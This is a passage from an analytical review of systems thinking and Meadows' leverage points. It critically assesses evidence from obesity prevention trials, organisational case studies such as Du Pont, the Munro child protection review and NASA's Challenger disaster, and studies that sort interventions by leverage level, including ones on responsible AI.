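RESPOND had no clear effect on any behaviour when all children were analysed together. Among boys, the share drinking at least five glasses of water a day rose by 15.2 percentage points relative to the comparison areas (0.9 to 29.6). However, the researchers tested 17 outcomes for all children, for girls and for boys, making 51 comparisons. Even if the programme had no effect, about two or three of these would be expected to reach statistical significance, so the water result could well be due to chance.

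The evidence of a benefit to quality of life is stronger. In WHO STOPS, scores fell in the comparison communities and held steady in the intervention communities, leaving a difference of 3.0 points after four years. Researchers consider 4.5 points the smallest difference that matters to a patient, so this benefit is probably modest. RESPOND's overall difference of 3.9 is also below that threshold, but the difference for boys was 7.4 (3.5 to 11.2), and their difference on the part of the survey about feelings, friendships and school was 9.9 (5.5 to 14.2). These two figures are swapped in the abstract. For girls, both differences were 0.4, with intervals from about −4 to 5.

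Nearly four-fifths of the 9.9-point effect for boys comes from the disappearance of a gap that existed before the programme began. In 2019, boys in the comparison areas scored 75.7 and those in the programme areas 67.9, a gap of 7.8 points. In 2022, the programme areas were ahead by 2.1 points, with 70.5 against 68.4. The programme may have closed the gap. But the two surveys covered mostly different children, so the comparison areas may instead have happened to have an unusually contented group of boys in 2019. Scores from earlier years would help show which explanation is more likely.

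### Few communities and interrupted trials

These trials included thousands of children but randomised whole communities, of which there were few. The plan for WHO STOPS was to rank its ten communities by size, pair them in order, and randomly choose one from each pair for the programme, which allows 2⁵, or 32, possible results. Even if the programme had no effect, the programme communities would do better in all five pairs, or worse in all five, in 2 of the 32 draws, or about 6% of the time. A comparison based only on the draw could therefore never have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, however well the programme worked.

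The published analyses could produce smaller p-values because they allowed for differences between schools, which outnumber communities. The 2016 plan for WHO STOPS was to allow for differences between communities. Using schools is reasonable if a school's community makes little difference to its results. RESPOND's researchers checked this and found that areas added almost no variation once they had accounted for schools, but ten areas are too few to be sure.

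Events also forced changes to each trial. The comparison communities in WHO STOPS were due to join the programme in 2017, but bushfires, staff turnover and other priorities delayed them until 2019. The delay gave the researchers a longer comparison, but they could not analyse a second group of communities starting the programme, as they had planned. In RESPOND, COVID-19 prevented the second five areas from starting, and the first five carried out only some of their actions. Nine of the ten areas spent 134 days in lockdown, and one comparison area spent 186. The share of schools taking part fell from 60% to 30%. The trial needed about 3,000 children at each survey to detect a BMI effect of 0.13, but its main analysis included 1,210 in 2019 and 919 in 2022.

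Strugnell and colleagues write that the Healthy Together study was "not a trial from the classical point of view". The government designed and ran the programme, and the researchers only measured what happened. Because the health department chose the areas at random, this is a less serious problem than the timing. The researchers took their first measurements a year after the programme began work, and the programme ended two years early when the federal government stopped funding it. Only about 15% of the schools invited in 2014 agreed to take part, and 12 schools took part in both years, so some of the apparent changes may be differences between schools.

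### Between the workshop and the child

A trial that compares only children's health at the end does not test separately whether the workshops changed what people understood, whether that changed what they did, and whether their actions changed children's health. Suppose the actions lower the average BMI z-score by 0.10 in communities that carry them out, but only half do. The average effect would then be 0.05, far too small for these trials to detect, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the actions didn't work.

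The trials offer little evidence about participants' understanding. RESPOND's researchers did not formally evaluate the training, so they don't know how much the local staff learned. For WHO STOPS, *Comprehensive application of a systems approach to obesity prevention* (Li, Alharbi and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews in one pilot community, where participants thought drawing the diagram had given them a shared picture of the problem. The interviews also revealed confusion about who was responsible for what, and the organisers had not adapted the workshops for people who knew little about health.

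Research on group model building in other fields is more encouraging. In 2002 Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases. Most reported that participants had learned something about their problem, but few included a comparison group. In 2016 Scott, Cavana and Cameron reviewed the quantitative studies published since that review. They found some evidence that group model building improves communication and agreement more than an ordinary facilitated meeting does, but no comparisons with other structured methods. They also wanted more objective measures than participants' survey answers.

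A group can agree on a diagram that is wrong, so better agreement doesn't guarantee better understanding. Most people in the department-store experiments couldn't tell when a stock was at its highest, and drawing arrows between causes may not correct that mistake. Researchers could give participants a similar problem, preferably not about obesity, before and after a workshop, and also give it to people who had attended an ordinary planning meeting.

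Le and colleagues counted 86 activities for children over two years in one WHO STOPS community and nine in another. The second community started two years later, during natural disasters, and kept losing staff. Both had held the workshops, so workshops alone don't guarantee much activity. The researchers had also planned to record activities in two comparison communities, but fires and floods prevented this.

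Le and colleagues used a 2019 survey that asked head teachers what their schools had spent on obesity prevention over the previous two years. They found no difference in spending between the 13 schools in programme communities and the 14 in comparison communities. This is discouraging, but the survey covered the period after the researchers had reduced their support, and it left out activity outside schools. There is somewhat better evidence that the RESPOND programme led to new activity, because local project staff watched the comparison areas and saw no relevant new actions there. Some RESPOND communities also used the workshop methods to plan for food shortages during the pandemic, which suggests they found the methods useful.

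The results for weight and quality of life are relevant to the third question, but they show only the combined effect of all three steps. To isolate the effect of the last step, researchers would have to measure what each area did and how many children it reached, then assign particular actions at random. Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the trials, found only three programmes that had used systems thinking from design through to evaluation, and judged that there was too little evidence to say whether the approach works.

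### Why the trials don't test Meadows' ranking

The trials can't separate the effects of systems thinking from those of the money and staff that came with it. WHO STOPS cost an average of A$382,905 per community over two years. About 70% of that went on setting up the local organisation, mostly on its staff, and only about 20% on the workshops. People hired to improve children's health might achieve something without a causal loop diagram. A fairer test would give the comparison communities the same money and staff, and leave out only the diagrams.

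Testing whether deeper leverage points work better would be harder still, because each community chose its own mixture of actions. Building a footpath changes physical structure, which Meadows ranks low, while removing sugary drinks from a hospital changes a rule, which she ranks much higher. No trial assigned some communities to change rules and others to change physical structure. Comparing the communities afterwards wouldn't solve this, because one that manages to change its rules may also have stronger leaders or fewer bushfires. Researchers could sort the actions with the Public Health 12, a version of Meadows' list that grew out of these programmes, but those other differences would remain.

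A direct test would give every community the same budget and randomly assign the kind of action each could take. It would have to be very large. WHO STOPS and RESPOND were each designed to detect a BMI effect of 0.13 with ten communities. The number of communities needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting the pooled effect of 0.036 would take about 13 times as many, or 130. Detecting a difference between two kinds of action would probably take several hundred, because even the whole programme has such a small effect.

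## Case studies of organisations

The obesity trials measured thousands of children but recorded little of what happened inside the communities. Case studies can provide that kind of detail. A researcher who interviews an organisation's staff and reads its records can find a plausible mechanism behind its problems, and sometimes trace it over several years. But a case study usually can't show whether things would have turned out differently under other conditions. There is only one NASA, so researchers can't compare it with another that kept its safety staff to see whether the accident would still have happened. This is less of a problem for a company like Du Pont, which had many similar chemical plants and changed only some of them.

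### The capability trap

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) try to explain why companies get so little from programmes to improve how they work. Earlier research had found that firms seriously committed to total quality management outperformed their competitors, yet fewer than 10% of the thousand largest American companies had a well-developed programme. Over a decade, Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors, chemicals and oil. Their explanation began with two programmes at a large carmaker, and they report seeing the same pattern in almost every organisation they studied.

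The explanation centres on a stock called capability, the useful output produced by an hour of work. Maintenance, training and fixing the causes of defects raise it slowly. It falls as machines wear, people leave and designs go out of date. When output falls short of a target, managers can press people to spend more time producing or more time improving, and either response forms a balancing loop that closes the gap. But the working week is finite, so pressure to produce eventually takes time from improvement. Capability then falls, the gap reopens and the pressure rises again, forming a reinforcing loop.

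Suppose a worker has 40 hours a week, spends eight of them on improvement and makes ten units in each of the other 32. Her capability, measured in units per hour, loses 2% each week and gains 0.025 for each hour of improvement, so gains and losses balance. The table shows her weekly output if her manager moves four hours between production and improvement, in either direction.

| Hours producing | Hours improving | At first | After 12 weeks | After 26 weeks | After a year | Eventually |
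| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 8 | 320 | 320 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 36 | 4 | 360 | 321 | 286 | 243 | 180 |
| 28 | 12 | 280 | 310 | 337 | 371 | 420 |

Output rises before it falls because hours move into production at once, while the stock of capability takes months to drain. A manager who reacts to the fall by moving still more hours into production is in the trap. The same loop can also help, since rising capability makes targets easier to meet and frees more time for improvement.

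In this example, output eventually peaks at 500 units a week if she spends half her time on improvement, and falls if she spends more.

Repenning and Sterman argue that managers tend to learn the wrong lesson from this trap, because the gain comes quickly and the damage comes late. Suppose a manager wants six more productive hours per person per week and increases the pressure. People give up two hours of breaks and web-surfing, then quietly take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees a six-hour gain and concludes that each person had been slacking for six hours a week, when the true figure was two. When capability later falls, the manager assumes they are slacking again.

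At one firm, the general manager demanded a new product development process and 50% more throughput within two years. When the process had little effect, managers blamed the engineers' "Wild West culture". The engineers said they had never had time to learn the new tools, and one remarked, "Someday I'd like to work on a project that actually uses it." The interviews are good evidence that the two groups explained the failure differently, but they don't prove the engineers right, since people who dislike a new process also tend to say they have no time for it.

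In 1991 Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but that its equipment was available 10–15% less. A team under Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, built a simulation and traced the problem to earlier cost cuts. Plants had skipped planned maintenance, so more machines broke down, and mechanics who were busy with repairs had even less time to prevent the next breakdown. To break this cycle, a plant would have to spend more and produce less for a while. The team turned its model into a role-playing game that took people through this period in a few hours, and about 1,200 people had attended the workshops by the end of 1992.

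At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by 20%. At 23 comparable plants outside the programme, the time between failures rose by only 5% and costs rose by 7%. But plants were not assigned to the programme at random, and those with energetic managers may have joined sooner and been better at maintenance anyway. Company-wide job cuts later limited how far the programme could spread, a risk one would expect from the theory.

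BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. In 1996 BP said it would close the refinery because it couldn't find a buyer at a good price, but in 1998 another company bought it for $215 million and kept it open. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. That comparison starts three years before the programme did, and the threat of closure may also have motivated staff. The early rise in costs fits the theory, but almost any new maintenance programme raises costs at first.

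A team at the Lima refinery stopped it from burning off surplus butane. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known how to do it for eight years, and Repenning and Sterman conclude that they had been held back only by the belief that they had no time or power to improve anything.

### Rules after tragedies

A later conference abstract, *The Capability Trap*, suggests that child protection services can fall into the same trap as factories. The best-known study of such services, the Munro Review in England, found a different loop, in which rules replaced skill.

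Social workers in England have to judge whether a child is safer with the family or in care, and a mistake either way can do great harm. Lane, Munro and Husemann (2016), in *Blending systems thinking approaches for organisational analysis*, write that in one year around 2010, child protection services received 607,500 reports of concern and drew up 35,700 protection plans, and 20 children died of deliberately inflicted injury, abuse or neglect.

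Some of these deaths become national scandals. In a House of Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 9th June 2011* (2011), a government speaker said that every past review had led to more legislation, longer rulebooks and further restructuring, without removing the basic problems. A University of Birmingham commentary describes the reforms after the inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old killed in 2000, as an attempt to make practice safe through standard procedures and close control of staff. By 2010 one key guidance document was 55 times as long as it had been in 1974.

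In June 2010 the government asked Eileen Munro, an academic and former social worker, to review England's child protection system. She wanted a method that could explain why well-meant reforms had failed, so David Lane and Elke Husemann brought in system dynamics. Lane had earlier dismissed archetypes as metaphorical thinking, but in the review he and his colleagues drew on Meadows' addiction structure, which she also called shifting the burden.

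Government control of child protection began as a balancing loop that worked as intended. The government wrote rules, checked whether staff followed them and tightened control where they didn't. A second balancing loop should have corrected the first. Children's circumstances vary enormously, so rigid rules lead to poorly fitted help and sometimes to serious errors, which should make officials doubt the rules. But when a case went wrong, an agency could defend itself by showing that it had followed procedure. This made procedures more attractive to frightened managers and hid some of the harm the procedures caused, so the sector asked for more of them. Lane, Munro and Husemann's *The Child Protection Jigsaw* calls this reinforcing loop "organisational addiction".

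A working group then drew a larger map of nearly 60 variables. For each past policy, it asked what problem the policy was meant to solve, what effect was intended and what else the policy did. For example, some assessments had taken too long and left children in danger, so the government set deadlines of 7 days for an initial assessment and 35 for a full one. Staff met the deadlines even when they hadn't had time to understand the family. The government also introduced case-management software with compulsory fields, and some staff in one study reported spending 60–80% of their available time at a computer. Both policies left less time or freedom for judgement. The group thought that unhappy staff then fell ill or resigned, which increased everyone else's workload and made the help worse still.

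Munro made 15 recommendations in 2011 and warned the government against picking out the ones it liked. The government accepted ten in full and five in principle. REF's *Child protection*, a statement of the impact of her research, reports this as accepting all 15. By 2013 the government had replaced 700 pages of statutory guidance with 100, removed the fixed assessment deadlines and appointed a chief social worker for children. Inspectors now had to talk to social workers and watch them work, as well as read their files. Two areas piloted a new way of investigating deaths and serious injuries, in which investigators looked for the reasons behind a professional's mistake instead of only identifying it.

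Later accounts are less positive. CYP Now's *Progress report paints mixed picture of child protection reforms* describes Munro's own follow-up in 2012, when several councils were adapting a model from Hackney in which support staff handle administration so that social workers can spend more time with families. In *Munro child protection reforms welcomed but pace needs to be accelerated*, the minister agreed that change was too slow. McNicoll (2017), in *The Munro Effect?*, found that the local impact was uneven, and one social worker said that colleagues were "drowning" in bureaucracy under managers still attached to box-ticking. Josh MacAlister led the next national review in 2022. Community Care's *Eileen Munro on the legacy of her child protection review* reports that both he and Munro criticised the level of bureaucracy, but that she had doubts about his proposals at a time when public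 services were short of money.

The loops suggest why cutting the rulebook might not have been enough. Lane and colleagues say that public anger after a child's death was one of the forces that drove the growth of rules. The reforms did little to reduce that anger. A local manager who still expects blame has a good reason to write new procedures when the national ones disappear.

The rules also have a rival explanation. *A Systems Approach to Policy Evaluation* points out that checking whether workers follow policy has been a general trend in public management for thirty years. If rulebooks grew just as fast in services that had no such scandals, fear of blame after a child's death would explain less than the diagram implies. Counting pages of guidance for several services before and after each scandal could test this.

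Lane and colleagues judge the review a success, but they are assessing their own work. Their main evidence is changes to rules and inspections, and praise from a senior civil servant. They don't show that children became safer, so the review is good evidence that a loop diagram can influence a government, but much weaker evidence that the influence was beneficial.

### Safety at NASA before and after Challenger

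In *Archetypes for organizational safety* (2006), Karen Marais, Joseph Saleh and Nancy Leveson proposed six archetypes of behaviour that often leads to accidents. Marais had already used such archetypes in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (2005) to explain how NASA came to lose the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

One of these archetypes is complacency. After an accident, an organisation trains people better and inspects more closely, and accidents become rarer. People then stop believing that one could happen, the inspections look like a waste of money, and managers with tight budgets cut them. Risk begins to rise, but well-maintained equipment doesn't fail immediately, so for a while the cut seems harmless. This is a balancing loop with a long delay, like the car dealer's, but nobody can count accumulated risk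 as she could count her cars.

After a launch pad fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA built one of the best safety programmes of its time. After the shuttle's test flights, NASA declared it operational, and several safety and quality offices lost staff or functions because managers thought routine flights needed less checking. Marais and Leveson recount in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* that the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident called what remained a "silent safety program".

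Other loops made this worse. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, with a second ring in each joint as a backup. The backup reassured managers enough to launch in cold weather, but when the first ring failed, the second failed too. The boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, already had a team studying damage to the rings, but administrative delays and uncooperative managers had slowed its work.

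Marais recommends monitoring risk continuously, instead of inferring safety from a lack of accidents, and tying safety goals to an outside standard. Meadows gives similar advice for drift to low performance. After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office and put a more senior official in charge of it. Many of the old faults had returned by 2003, when NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. NASA's account of its own history (2013) describes a pendulum in which cost pressure and success lead to cuts in safety measures, and failures lead to their return.

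A balancing loop with a long delay tends to swing like a pendulum, but luck can produce a similar history. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If the risk had been a constant 2% on every flight, with no complacency, the first 24 flights would still have had a 62% chance of all returning safely. A run of successes followed by a disaster therefore isn't evidence that risk was rising. The record of safety offices shrinking before the accident is better evidence, because investigators could establish it without relying on the outcome.

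That record still can't show that a stronger safety programme would have stopped the launch. Marais notes that people usually recognise the erosion of safety goals only in hindsight, and investigators rarely examine organisations that cut inspections and had no accident. In a 2009 review, Silbey observes that a broken "safety culture" had become a familiar explanation for disasters, while sociologists who study disasters tend to be more sceptical of the idea.

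Marais also gives an aviation example that comes closer to an experiment. When the Federal Aviation Administration promised not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions, reports tripled. When it withdrew the promise, they fell to about a sixth. Because reports rose and fell with the rule, coincidence is less likely than it would be with a single change. This is good evidence that fear of punishment keeps people from sharing information, though not that the extra reports made flying safer.

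### Rural veterans and their doctors

About 4.7 million American veterans live in rural areas, and many have trouble seeing a family doctor. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs more than 800 local clinics, and a 2018 law lets veterans see other doctors at the VA's expense if, for example, the average drive to a VA clinic is at least 30 minutes. In *Long drives and red tape*, Kenzie, Patzel and colleagues (2022) drew on interviews with 41 people in Oregon, Washington and Idaho to find out why access was still difficult. The interviewees were veterans, officers who help veterans claim benefits, and staff from inside and outside the VA.

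The researchers turned the interviews into a causal loop diagram and presented it to 13 people in two online sessions. The finished diagram has 94 variables, 144 arrows and 121 feedback loops, 16 of them named. Nobody in the sessions disputed an arrow or asked to remove one. This is reassuring but not independent confirmation, since ten of the 13 had already been interviewed. Kenzie and colleagues say that the arrows represent what people believe causes what.

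Part of the diagram shows a shortage of VA doctors. In a reinforcing loop, doctors with too many patients burn out and leave, which gives the remaining doctors more patients. Recruitment is a balancing loop that should fill the gap. But the VA can also send patients to outside doctors, which reduces the pressure to hire and may lower its staffing target. Kenzie and colleagues identify this as drifting goals, another name for drift to low performance. It could equally be shifting the burden, because outside help weakens the effort to solve the problem within the VA. Choosing between them depends on whether the VA really lowered its targets, and the evidence here is mostly veterans' fears that it would.

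The researchers then sorted possible changes by Meadows' twelve leverage points. They put the driving-distance limit under numbers, replacing fax machines under stock-and-flow structure, and clearer communication from the VA under information flows. They put the VA's conflict between improving access and keeping money inside its own system under goals, near the top of the list, and a single-payer health system under paradigms.

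Some of these choices are debatable. The list puts a bigger VA healthcare budget under rules, fifth in Meadows' ranking, although she uses budgets as a typical example of numbers. It treats a single-payer system as a paradigm, but this might be a change of rules that follows from a new paradigm. Kenzie and colleagues conclude that structural changes to the VA have the greatest potential leverage, but they base this on Meadows' ranking, not on measurements. They were using the results to develop a programme and had no effects on access to report.

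The exercise was probably still useful, because a planning group that starts with the distance limit might never discuss the VA's conflicting incentives, and a list with an empty row for goals prompts it to do so. Asking a second group to plan from the same interviews without the list would show whether the list makes a difference.

### Who draws the boundary

Some factors in the veterans' diagram affect others, but the diagram shows no causes for them. One is whether veterans feel they belong at the VA. Kenzie and colleagues say they could have linked this feeling to bad experiences of VA care, but left out the link to keep the diagram simple. They add that setting such boundaries is part of the modellers' job.

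Critical systems thinkers object to leaving the choice of a system's boundary to modellers. Werner Ulrich argues that whoever draws the boundary also decides whose interests and knowledge count. Users of his method ask who benefits from a plan, who controls the resources, who counts as an expert and who speaks for people affected by the plan but not involved in it. They ask each question about both how things are and how they ought to be. Michael Jackson, a British systems researcher, classifies systems methods partly by whether they suit groups whose members share aims, groups whose members disagree but can compromise, or groups in which some members can coerce the rest. A method designed for the first kind of group can mislead when used on the third.

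In the veterans' diagram, TriWest, the private company that arranged outside care, appears through referral errors with no causes shown. Veterans complained about the company, but it wasn't among the groups interviewed, so the diagram can't show why the errors happen or what the company would need to stop making them.

The diagram also has a reinforcing loop labelled "institutional stability", in which a well-funded VA lobbies Congress effectively and so wins more funding. Money spent on outside doctors weakens that loop. The label makes this look like a loss for everyone, but a veteran who lives two hours from a VA clinic may prefer a weaker VA and a doctor nearby. That veteran's interests conflict with the VA's, and an arrow with a minus sign shows this poorly.

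Social Work Action Network's *Critical observations on the Munro Review of Child Protection* makes a similar complaint, arguing that the review ignored wider debates about social workers' lack of power. In the network's view, the review made front-line staff responsible for a better service without giving them more colleagues, time or money. This is a serious criticism, because freedom to use professional judgement is little use to social workers who have too many cases to think about any of them properly.

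Meadows would agree with much of this. She taught that the world has no separate systems, and that people draw boundaries to suit the question they are asking and should redraw them for each new one. Her concern with who controls the rules shows that she did not ignore power. But if the boundary depends on the question, it matters a great deal who chooses the question, and Meadows, unlike Ulrich, offers no procedure for deciding that.

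The Munro Review partly answers the objection by mixing methods. Lane and colleagues argue, citing Jackson, that each systems approach reveals something different about an organisation. They combined loop diagrams with the management theorist Chris Argyris's work on how people cover up mistakes, so their diagram shows fear and self-protection as causes. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* reports more than 450 submissions of evidence. Munro's advisory group included two young people who had been through the system and an adoptive mother who had fostered more than 100 children.

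As Lane and colleagues describe it, however, the group did not include a parent whose child social workers had taken away. Such parents could have sent in evidence, but they might have drawn the diagram differently. In the diagram, social workers' freedom to use their judgement is a good thing that rules reduce. A parent who thinks that judgement was wrong may have no protection except a rule. A review could ask parents to draw their own diagram, then publish both and say where they differ.

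The online version of Kenzie and colleagues' diagram lets readers see only the links that came from one group, such as veterans or VA staff. The veterans' links are almost identical to those from the officers who help them claim benefits, while staff at outside clinics add problems with payment and record sharing. Learning how TriWest sees its own errors would require another set of interviews.

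## Studies that sort interventions by leverage point

Researchers most often use Meadows' list of twelve leverage points to sort material by level, as one group did with possible changes to rural veterans' health care. Others have sorted published research, government plans or staff complaints, then counted how many fell at each level. They often find many actions near the bottom of the list and few near the top, and conclude that people are neglecting the changes that would have the most effect.

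### From a pile of plans to a percentage

Researchers first collect documents or interviews and list the actions in them. They define each level, and ideally two people then independently assign the actions to levels. The two compare their answers, sharpen the definitions where they disagreed, settle the remaining cases and count the actions at each level.

Agreement between coders can look better than it is, because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two people each put 75 of 100 actions under "numbers" and 25 at higher leverage points. If they did this at random, they would still agree on about 62. If they actually agree on 80, they have achieved a little under half of the possible improvement on chance. This fraction, called Cohen's kappa, is 0.47 here, which is mediocre.

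### Food and energy

The largest of these studies covers research on making food and energy systems more sustainable. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, found 1,906 papers in two databases and kept the 301 that examined or proposed a specific intervention. They tested their coding scheme on 12 papers, compared answers, refined the scheme and cross-checked one another's later work.

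Across Abson's four groups, 41% of the codings were for interventions that changed parameters, 17% for feedbacks, 37% for design and 5% for intent. One intervention could count in several groups, so these are shares of all codings, not of papers. If ten papers all studied a subsidy, which counts as a parameter, and five also studied food labels, parameters would get 10 of the 15 codings, or 67%, even though every paper studied one.

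A 37% share for design seems high for a field accused of ignoring deep change. The largest part of it was new knowledge, which Dorninger and colleagues coded as an information flow. They suspect that researchers naturally recommend more research. They also conclude that rules get too little attention. They may be right, but the 37% isn't evidence for this because it combines rules with information.

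The shares also depend on which fields the papers come from. Engineering studies mostly dealt with parameters, while studies of local food and social problems dealt more with design and intent. If the databases had held fewer engineering papers, the shares for design and intent would have been larger, even if governments had done the same things.

### Obesity plans

Johnston, Matteson and Finegood (2014), in *Systems science and obesity policy*, coded 12 documents meant to influence obesity planning, mostly reports from American and Canadian authorities. They used a shorter version of Meadows' list with five levels: paradigm, goals, system structure, feedback and delays, and structural elements. *The ENCOMPASS framework*, a guide to evaluating public health programmes, describes these five levels as overlapping less than her original twelve.

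*Whole systems approaches to diet and healthy weight* (Breslin, Fakoya and colleagues, 2024) reports that 76% of the recommended strategies in the Johnston study were at the lowest level, which includes health campaigns and improvements to the places where people eat and exercise. A target of 5% for childhood obesity is classed as a goal, and a plan to evaluate a new tax on unhealthy food is classed as feedback. Each recommendation counts once whatever its size, so a leaflet has the same weight as a national network of cycle paths.

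Obesity plans from English councils showed a similar pattern. For *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?*, researchers looked for plans from Southampton and 19 comparable authorities in early 2019 and obtained them from ten. Most of the actions were at the level of numbers, and few dealt with delays or feedback loops, although two authorities had actions at ten of the eleven levels examined. One researcher did the coding and discussed it with colleagues.

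The items this researcher coded near the top of Meadows's list were often aspirations. The researcher put "Make healthy weight a priority for all" under paradigms, although writing it in a plan changes nobody's assumptions, and put hiring staff under numbers, although it at least changes what a council can do. The researchers did separate plans that only described a better future from those that criticised current assumptions, and most plans only described a better future.

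*A secondary analysis of the childhood obesity prevention Cochrane Review* provides a comparison that these counts lack, though it uses a different scheme, based on the social causes of ill health. Of 242 intervention efforts in 153 studies, 58% targeted individual lifestyle, but only 16% of the 226 causes on a Public Health England list were lifestyle factors. The gap is large, but a count of causes doesn't show how much each one contributes.

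### Rewriting the list for community health

Bolton, Whelan and colleagues (2022) kept all twelve levels in *The Public Health 12 framework* because they thought shorter lists lost useful distinctions. They reworded the levels for health workers and added examples from 31 Australian communities, including those in the WHO STOPS and RESPOND obesity trials. The core team held 25 meetings of about two hours each and wrote five drafts. After the third draft, they asked an outside reviewer to code some actions, found that some of the reviewer's coding differed from theirs, and changed the wording again.

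Some interventions clearly fit their categories, such as new drinking fountains in towns that had none (stock-and-flow structure) and sharing measurements of local children's height and weight (information flows). Other classifications are surprising. Bolton and colleagues put a sign showing the sugar content of soft drinks under numbers, though its only effect is to inform people. They classed a health service café's switch to healthy food only as a balancing loop and a junior basketball league's water-only policy as a rule, three ranks higher, though both policies restrict what people can have.

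The team placed a regional water authority's project to improve the taste of tap water under paradigms, the second-highest level, reasoning that the authority had broadened its remit from safe water to safe water that people want to drink. That could just as well be a new goal, and a stricter coder might call the project a better filter. The team found no real example of the top level, transcending paradigms, so it invented one.

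The same difficulty appears in a study of child and adolescent mental health services in Belgium. In *Soliciting stakeholders’ views on the organization of child and adolescent mental health*, Vandenbroeck, Dechenne and colleagues (2013) interviewed ten influential people, most of them child psychiatrists, and sorted their complaints by Meadows' levels. They then compared the results with round-table discussions among 30 others. They gave no percentages, which was sensible because many complaints fitted several levels. They listed waiting lists under stock-and-flow structure, delays and reinforcing loops. They put a lack of data for making decisions under rules, although one might expect it under information.

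This overlap is a serious problem for a count, but it can help with a diagnosis. Belgian waiting lists were long partly because there were too few places and partly because parents put a child on the list at several institutions to be safe. If 1,000 children were each on four lists, the lists would show 4,000 names. More places would ease the shortage, but only a central register would reveal the double counting. A planner who had filed waiting lists under a single level might have missed one of these remedies.

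### Where does "deep" begin?

In *Applying a systems thinking approach*, Thystrup, Ogunbiyi and Hald (2025) studied the monitoring of foodborne disease in Africa. They drew on a workshop in Arusha, Tanzania, where specialists from five African countries identified 33 factors that affect surveillance. The researchers linked these factors in causal loop diagrams, matched the loops to archetypes and picked out leverage points. They classed three as deep (public trust, compliance with food safety practices, and data sharing between sectors) and five as shallow, including laboratories' capacity to diagnose disease, funding, and the number of cases.

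The paper defines deep as the top three ranks on Meadows' list and shallow as everything from rank 4 down. Data sharing is an information flow, which is rank 6, so it counts as shallow. The number of cases is the outcome that surveillance is supposed to help reduce. It is hardly a leverage point, and Koskimäki warned against confusing outcomes with leverage points.

Thystrup and colleagues also seem to have mislabelled one loop as balancing. Poor laboratories record fewer cases, so awareness falls, funding falls and the laboratories get worse. Every step pushes in the same direction, which makes the loop reinforcing. If so, money for laboratories could start a self-reinforcing improvement, and this "shallow" point might be a good place to begin.

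Thystrup and colleagues then compared five imagined ten-year futures and judged the one with high trust, high compliance and high data sharing to be the best. This result was almost inevitable, since each of the other four had less of at least one of the three. The specialists from the workshop reviewed the results, but nobody simulated the futures or measured any change in disease.

An earlier study of resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs was also unlikely to produce a surprising result. Matthiessen, Hald and Vigre (2022) wrote in the methods section of *System Mapping of Antimicrobial Resistance to Combat a Rising Global Health Crisis* that they expected a deep leverage point to lie in society's norms and values, not in how much of these drugs people use.

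Even when coders agree on every action, a study's main result depends on how they group the leverage points. The table regroups the food and energy results under two other schemes: the Action Scales Model, a four-level version of Meadows' list that Bolton and colleagues describe, and the division that Thystrup and colleagues define.

| Meadows' ranks | Share of codings | Abson's groups | Action Scales Model | Thystrup and colleagues |
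| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–12 | 41% | Parameters | Events | Shallow |
| 7–9 | 17% | Feedbacks | Structures | Shallow |
| 4–6 | 37% | Design | Structures | Shallow |
| 1–3 | 5% | Intent | Goals and beliefs | Deep |

Parameters are the largest category in Abson's grouping, but under the Action Scales Model most of the interventions (54%) change structures, which sounds much more ambitious. The share of shallow interventions is 58% if "shallow" means feedbacks and parameters, as it often does, but 95% under the definition in the foodborne disease study.

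### Responsible AI

Researchers have also applied the list to responsible AI, a loose term for efforts to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. In *Five Ps*, Nabavi and Browne (2022) reduce Meadows' twelve points to four zones, with the problem itself as the fifth P. They illustrate the zones with a social media company whose software spreads misinformation and extremism.

| Zone | What changes | What the company might do |
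| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter | Adjustable details of the software | Correct biases in its content-moderation models |
| Process | How people design, build and run the software | Recruit a more diverse team, train staff and publish guidelines |
| Pathway | Information, rules and power | Set up an ethics review board |
| Purpose | Goals, values and assumptions | Aim for social cohesion instead of engagement |

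Nabavi and Browne argue that if the company still makes its money from engagement, better moderation won't stop its models from promoting inflammatory posts. This is plausible, and it is a reason to look beyond the first zone. But the zones are less separate than they appear in the table. A recommendation system promotes engaging posts because its programmers gave engagement a large weight in a formula. If they changed the formula to favour posts that people on both sides of an argument like, they would change both a parameter and the system's purpose.

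Nabavi and Browne also claim that most work on responsible AI consists of low-order fixes, but they don't support this with a count. They mention that the OECD was tracking more than 300 AI policy initiatives in 2021, which they could have sampled. They describe the zones as a tool for thinking and not a fixed hierarchy, though they also say that changes of purpose have the most potential.

In *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), Ruster took four barriers to responsible AI from existing research and mapped them onto the four zones. The barriers were that developers regard technology as neutral, employees lack the power to act, responsibility is split among many people, and an organisation's culture may not value responsibility. These barriers spanned all four zones, but technical approaches, such as software toolkits that look for bias in data, reached only the parameter and process zones.

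On the barrier of power, Ruster cites research by Widder and colleagues in which software engineers spotted a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist. Many did nothing because they feared for their income, future jobs or visas. A better checklist would not have helped them, but protection for employees who object might have.

The general mismatch is less informative because it follows partly from a definition. Ruster describes technical approaches as those that treat responsible AI as a problem with known solutions, which an organisation can apply through its existing structures and procedures. Such approaches can hardly change those structures as well. Ruster's table doesn't assign any of the six alternatives Ruster recommends to the parameter zone, which is a good reason to use them alongside technical approaches, as Ruster wants.

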